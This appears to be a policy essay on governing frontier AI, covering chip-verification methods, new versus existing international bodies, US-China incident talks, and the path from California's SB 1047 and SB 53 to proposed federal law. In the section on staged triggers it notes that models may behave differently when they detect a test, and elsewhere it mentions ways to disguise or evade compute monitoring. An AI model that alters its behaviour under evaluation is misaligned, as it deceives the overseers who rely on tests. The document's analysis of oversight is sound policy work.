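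| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centers and count chips | Possible immediately | Usable now |
| Owners register their chips | High; under a year | Near-term |
| Servers locate a chip by how fast it replies | High; 2–4 years | Near-term, in software |
| Chips run code in a sealed area that outsiders can check | Medium; 1–4 years | Needs research |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip enforces rules | Medium; 2–5 years | Needs research |

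These proposals agree that inspection is technically the easiest way to verify compliance. But it may be the hardest for governments to accept, because it brings foreign officials into a country's most valuable data centers. Tamper-proof hardware would reduce the need for visits, but engineers haven't yet built it to the standard that a treaty would require. A government that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to accept inspectors.

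The two studies disagree about how feasible it is to prevent large training runs by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions don't. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. Ansari considers such limits speculative if designers have to build them into the chips, though he thinks outside equipment could limit the size of clusters fairly soon. He also cites a warning that developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are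 small by frontier standards, but a state that wanted to cheat could try the same method.

Software that recognizes AI training has similar limits. Researchers have identified training jobs with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but the people running those jobs weren't trying to disguise them.

Timing is the hardest problem in Ansari's account. He cites an estimate that developing controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years, and that such chips would need another four years to become common. He puts the total at six to eight years or more. Governments can impose the controls only while a few friendly countries dominate chipmaking, and he thinks that dominance might erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are one engineer's reading of published work. If they are roughly right, governments would have to start the research now,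 before agreeing on a treaty. Ansari advises them to fund that research but not to pass laws that assume the hardware already works.

### New bodies or old ones

Supporters of existing bodies can accept much of this and still object to a new agency. Many international rules are already broad enough to cover AI, and states have applied old law to new technology before, as with submarines and cyberattacks. Where the rules fall short, governments can give an existing organization a new task. Maas and Villalobos list proposals to add an AI committee to the G20 and to change the mandates of UNESCO's AI research centre and of an international standards body. These organizations already have members and staff, and a deadlock in one need not stop work in another.

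In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of international regimes for trade, the environment and other subjects to compare a central AI organization with governance spread across many institutions. A central organization would have more political influence, and governments would save the cost of sending experts to many separate forums. It could also stop states from choosing whichever forum has the weakest rules. But large organizations adapt slowly, and founders have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. They conclude that the result depends on the organization's design, and that a bad central body that is hard to replace could be worse than leaving the work divided among existing institutions.

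The better choice depends on the task. Existing organizations can compare national rules, publish scientific assessments and agree on terms for reporting incidents. None of them has the right of inspection needed to confirm that a rival state has stopped a training run, and working together wouldn't give them that right. The breadth problem also affects the two designs above. Belfield leaves China out, accepting fewer members in exchange for stricter rules, while Scher and colleagues want both strict rules and nearly every state as a member.

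### What the IAEA's history suggests

In 1946, the year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

The IAEA opened in 1957 with the more modest purpose of spreading civilian nuclear technology while making sure that nobody used its help to build weapons. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT followed in 1968, and the agency adopted its standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material in the early 1970s, a quarter-century after Hiroshima. By then five countries had nuclear weapons. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons program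 from routine inspections, and governments agreed on stronger inspection powers in 1997.

This history partly supports both sides. The ambitious plan of 1946 collapsed and the modest IAEA, founded in 1957, grew, as people who prefer gradual change would expect. But the IAEA was itself a new institution, and its inspectors now do things that no older body could have done. Critics have called it a failure as a model for AI. Belfield replies that it is remarkably successful by most assessments, and that 92% of UN members belong to it.

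The Baruch Plan is also evidence against Scher and colleagues' claim that leaders who understood the extreme risks would find the will to act. Leaders in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, but the plan still failed because they distrusted each other. Scher and colleagues could answer that a bomb is useful to the state that owns it, whereas uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its builder along with everyone else. If leaders believed that, each would have a reason to stop even if the others didn't, and agreement should be easier than it was over the bomb. But a leader who thinks the system would probably obey would still have a reason to race, because the system, like the bomb, would be useful to the state that owns it.

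In other ways, AI looks harder to control than nuclear material. Ansari notes that border guards can detect radioactive material but not a chip, and that a thief can copy a model's weights, which nobody can do with uranium. The IAEA also depends on states' consent and can't shut down a reactor.

The NPT also allowed the five countries that already had nuclear weapons to keep them, so the IAEA has never had to police the leading powers' arsenals. A body that limited frontier AI would have to begin with the leading powers. The closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory for 13 years. They agreed to this without creating a large international agency, but they did so more than 40 years after Hiroshima.

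### The United Nations and the talks with China

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can carry out inspections or make binding decisions. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, and 117 countries voted in favour.

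China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated this position after President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At that meeting the two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The agreement was part of a package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

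The channel needed no treaty or new organization, which is probably why the two leaders could agree on it in a single visit. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a warning, or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's is narrow. The president could therefore promise to warn China about incidents that no company has a federal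 duty to report to him. A reporting statute, which many people want for domestic reasons, would help fix this.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. Scher and colleagues could see the talks as a first stage of their plan, which would also begin with transparency. But two governments can exchange warnings for years without accepting any limit on what they build.

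In a more ambitious deal, American officials could offer China the advanced chips it wants in return for inspections that give the United States assurance about Chinese models, much as Belfield's agreement would. Trump has said that he doesn't want to share the American lead, so such an offer is unlikely soon. China could also expel the inspectors after the chips arrived. American officials could respond by switching off the chips only if engineers had built in that control, and research on how to do so has barely begun.

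## How much a proposal should ask for

A treaty with inspectors would reduce the danger from frontier AI much more than a reporting law would, but governments are much less likely to adopt the treaty. An advocate with limited time has to decide which to work for. The simplest way to compare them is to multiply each proposal's chance of adoption by the good it would do.

### The expected-effect comparison

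Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest law has a 60% chance of passing and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 10%. An ambitious law has a 3% chance and would cut the risk by 80%. The expected cuts are

modest: 0.60 × 10% = 6%

ambitious: 0.03 × 80% = 2.4%.

The modest law looks much better. But if a crisis raised the ambitious law's chance of passing to 15%, its expected cut would be 12%, twice the modest law's.

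An advocate who must choose between the laws before knowing whether a crisis will come has to estimate how likely one is. If the probability is *c*, the ambitious law's expected cut is 2.4% + 9.6% × *c*, which equals the modest law's 6% when *c* is 37.5%. But a crisis would probably help the modest law too. If it raised that law's chance from 60% to 90%, the ambitious law would be better only if the probability of a crisis were above about 55%. Two people who agree about what each law would do can therefore back different ones because they disagree about how likely a crisis is.

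This comparison assumes that neither law affects the other's chances of passing. But legislators often pass a modest law and return to the subject later, and the first law can make the second easier or harder to pass. The table gives the total expected cut if an advocate works for the modest law now and the ambitious law later, assuming that the ambitious law would replace the modest one.

| Strategy | Ambitious law's chance is otherwise 3% | Ambitious law's chance is otherwise 15% |
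|---|---|---|
| Modest law first, and passing it doubles the later chance | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| Modest law first, and passing it changes nothing | 8.2% | 17.1% |
| Modest law first, and passing it rules out the ambitious law | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Ambitious law only | 2.4% | 12.0% |

If the ambitious law is very unlikely to pass, the modest law is worth passing even if it rules out the ambitious one. But if the ambitious law has more than a 12.5% chance of passing, an advocate who expects the modest law to rule it out should hold out for the ambitious one. Settling for the modest law is therefore riskiest when the ambitious one has a realistic chance of passing.

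A weak rule can also make people less careful. Suppose the modest law makes developers' models 10% less likely to cause a disaster, but hospitals and power companies trust the models more because the state appears to supervise them, and that extra trust raises the risk by 15%. The law then increases the overall risk by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035).

### Second best and path dependence

In standard economic theory, an economy is efficient if several conditions all hold, such as every price equalling the cost of producing one more unit. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot be met, satisfying the others is not generally the best policy, and such a partial reform can make matters worse. Suppose a monopoly keeps its output low and also pollutes a river. If the government breaks up the monopoly but doesn't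 tax the pollution, prices fall towards the cost of producing one more unit and output rises, but the river gets dirtier, and this harm may outweigh the benefit.

Similarly, a full regime for frontier AI might require tests before release and inspections of how developers use models internally. If legislators enact only the tests, developers have a reason to keep their most capable models in-house, where no outsider examines them. OpenAI said a model it had kept in-house was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

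The theorem shows only that nobody can infer the value of part of a regime from the value of the whole, not that a partial regime is usually worse than none. An advocate therefore has to examine the particular part on offer.

A process is path dependent when early choices make some later choices easier and others harder, so the result depends on the order of events. During the Second World War, the US government limited wage increases but let employers offer health insurance, and it later exempted that insurance from income tax. Tens of millions of workers came to rely on it, and Congress built the Affordable Care Act of 2010 around it. In other cases, the first step made the next one easier. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, but Congress brought most of them in during the 1950s, when an agency already had the staff and records to pay their pensions.

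A partial step is likely to lead to a stronger rule if it gives an agency staff, information or powers that the stronger rule would need, and if legislators remain free to add to it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues for early federal legislation partly on this ground. He writes that serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years, and that no government can build the expertise for it in days or even months.

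A partial step is likely to block a stronger rule if it bars other legislatures from acting, or if it gives companies a benefit they will fight to keep, such as the legal immunity in the first version of California's SB 813. It can also block a stronger rule by convincing voters that the government has dealt with the problem.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature tried an ambitious law in 2024 and a modest one in 2025. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

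The first, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan before training began and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. From 2026 they would have needed an independent audit every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. Brice (2024) reports in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill.

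Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a bill covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

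The objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is a reason to cover more models, whereas the objection about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer uses. The law that Newsom signed a year later also identifies frontier developers by the computing power they use. Either he had changed his mind about such thresholds, or he had objected more to the duties in SB 1047 than to its coverage.

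After vetoing Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations and became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

| Part of the law | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one |
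| Incident reports | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

SB 53 kept the duties to disclose and dropped the ones that would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July draft, notes that the bill set no specific standards for safety plans and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The committee proposed adding mandatory audits, delayed until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

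Newsom's worry about false security applies to SB 53 at least as well as to the bill he vetoed. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. He says the law gives California no realistic way to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors do. Someone who knows only that xAI has published a state-mandated safety framework might think the company is safer than the framework shows. But anyone can read the framework and see how little detail it gives. Some developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, but the law now requires every large developer to publish one.

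### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban, like the one in SB 1047, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's modest law. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lets the state's Department of Financial Services make some rules, which could require fuller disclosure. New York was able to copy California's text, but people who wanted a weaker bill could also cite it as a respectable alternative.

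Illinois went further than California in May 2026, when its legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Bullock, who already counts it among the state laws on frontier AI, reports that its disclosure rules are substantially the same as California's but that it also requires outside audits. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't expressly let any Illinois agency write detailed rules for audits. Bullock would have the federal government set the standards so that auditors don't compete on leniency. He prefers the federal government because the Commerce Department has decades of experience with complex regulation.

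### The federal effort to displace state laws

Federal law could end this spread from state to state by preempting, or displacing, state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Congress first tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

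Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the other methods the executive branch then tried. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly displace laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024 where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC answers that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to displace state law. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory by late November.

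Lawsuits may have led Colorado to weaken its Act before any court ruled on them. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a new law based on giving notice. EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado businesses had also complained about the original, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

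Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock calls the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but he would not pass it as written.

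He likes what it would add. Some of its disclosure rules copy SB 53 almost word for word, but the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the documents, so a plan like xAI's might no longer be enough. CAISI would license auditors and write rules about their conflicts of interest. But the draft doesn't clearly require a developer to do anything if an auditor finds its safeguards inadequate, which could create false assurance.

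Bullock mainly objects to what states would have to give up. For three years, they could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would leave existing state laws like SB 315 in force. Bullock's reading, that it would block them, is more convincing, since the draft defines developing a model to include evaluating it and deciding whether it meets the thresholds for release. Careful drafting probably wouldn't save a state law either. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because in practice the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots might be struck down if developers could comply only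 by changing how they train their models.

The draft would therefore have both kinds of path-dependent effect. Its federal provisions would build an agency that a stronger law could use, but its preemption clause would stop state legislatures, which have acted more readily than Congress, from passing stronger laws. Bullock fears that the draft would leave the country indefinitely with a framework designed for the models of 2026. The three-year limit reduces this danger, but Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill died after the White House opposed it, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

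Supporters of a single rulebook also have a reasonable case. At the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The burden on small firms is also a weaker argument for preempting frontier laws, because these mostly apply to a handful of very large developers.

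The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only where the Act imposes its own, which is on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Act would also add the emergency power to restrict a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, although an official might still cite a different ground.

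On November 19 Trahan proposed going further by making the federal rules a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is also adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. A floor would remove most of the danger of locking in a weak rule, but it would also remove most of what industry hoped to gain from the bill and so lose some Republican votes.

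None of this is law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that Obernolte hopes the House will pass the summer legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. None of the December 1 panelists predicted a comprehensive statute within a year.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

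On paper, the companies promised to be audited, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. The promise could make a later law easier to pass, because a company that already pays an auditor has less reason to oppose a statute that makes its competitors do the same. But legislators who dislike regulation can cite the Accord as proof that they don't need to act. To take advantage of the companies' weaker opposition and make the Accord harder to cite against regulation, Congress could write the same three commitments into a bill and see which companies object.

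### Whether the modest law led to more

The sequence of events seems to support people who favour small steps. California required disclosure in 2025 through SB 53, Illinois legislators added audits in 2026, and members of Congress then proposed federal rules, licensed auditors and an emergency power to restrict models. Each later text copied some of its wording from the one before. At the least, SB 53 did not stop legislators from asking for more.

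It is harder to show that SB 53 caused them to ask for more. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to support a bill. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. These events may be why legislators did more than copy California's law. They might also have led to a federal bill without SB 53, though with different wording and perhaps more slowly.

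The failed bill may deserve some credit too. In a statement on the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the bill had "inspired a national movement". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the veto led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53. An ambitious proposal can also make a modest one look moderate, and the expected-effect comparison leaves out this benefit.

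The stronger parts of SB 1047 have done less well. Neither California nor New York has since enacted the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York removed such a ban to match California. As of December 2026, a modest law had spread quickly and gained audits in one state, but it hadn't led any American legislature to enact a power to stop a release.

### Recommending a direction

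Some methods avoid choosing between one modest and one ambitious proposal. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call theirs a "vector field" approach, after the diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows which way to move from there. They ask how a person's priorities should change if superintelligent AI is coming, without defending one ideal policy. If the person now gives some aim a weight of *X*, the new weight should be *f*(*X*). The function might add a fixed amount to everyone's current weight.

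For model releases, the method would have someone who wants no regulation accept incident reports, and someone who already accepts reports consider compulsory tests. Both can follow the advice without first agreeing on how much government they want. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the method works only if circumstances push people with different values in similar directions. Otherwise *f* is just a "lookup table" with a separate answer for each ideology. They also leave out changes that would help one party only by hurting another.

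The theory of the second best is a serious problem for this method. Whether a step towards a good destination is an improvement depends on what else is in place. For example, publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests is useful if officials can hold back a model that fails, but otherwise it may mainly help criminals choose a model. Knowing which direction to move in also doesn't settle how far to go. A legislator who agrees that the country needs more testing still has to decide whether the tests take 30 days or 90. Bostrom and colleagues accept that developing concrete policies would require further work.

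### Staged plans with triggers

A legislature can also enact a strong rule now but have it take effect only when a stated condition is met. A statute might require incident reports immediately, but require licences only once a government tester finds that a model can carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided. People who expect such a model next year get the rule they want, and those who think it is decades away give up little by voting for it. Developers also know in advance what would trigger the stricter duties.

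The trigger has to be something officials can observe before the harm occurs, which is hard to find. Developers run most of the tests and would have a reason not to look for the result that would trigger licensing. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A trigger based on actual damage would be easier to observe, but it might come too late.

Legislators can also cancel a trigger once it starts to impose losses. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. The formula required cuts almost every year from 2002. Congress allowed the first cut, then overrode the formula 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Frontier developers are at least as well placed as doctors to ask for a postponement. A trigger still changes the default, since opponents would have to pass a new law to stop licensing.

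### Plans ready for a policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explains how subjects reach the federal agenda through three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, often for years before anybody in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections and changes in public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the moment.

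The events of 2026 fit this description. Mythos, the shutdown of Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face made frontier AI an urgent problem within a few months. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes the summer as evidence that the government had no institutions ready for such events. SB 53 supplied tested wording, which helps explain how a 269-page federal draft could appear only two months after Mythos. The November elections then changed the politics. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 senators, although a bill normally needs 60 votes and Trump can veto it. They also report that, in preparation for the next window, more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, and that a business group has published a plan that would let the government halt deployment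 of catastrophically risky models.

In the opening comparison, an advocate needs a prepared plan to benefit when a crisis raises the ambitious law's chance of passing from 3% to 15%. Writing the plan takes little work, and the advocate can still support a modest law in the meantime.

But waiting for a window means relying on a warning disaster that is bad enough to make Congress act and small enough to survive. An unadopted plan does nothing about the harm that opens the window, and the worst risks might arrive without a smaller accident first. The crisis also determines which danger gets attention. After Mythos, the White House built its testing scheme around cyberattacks alone. A drafter can partly guard against this by writing separate provisions for different dangers and revising them as models change, so the text still works when somebody asks for it.
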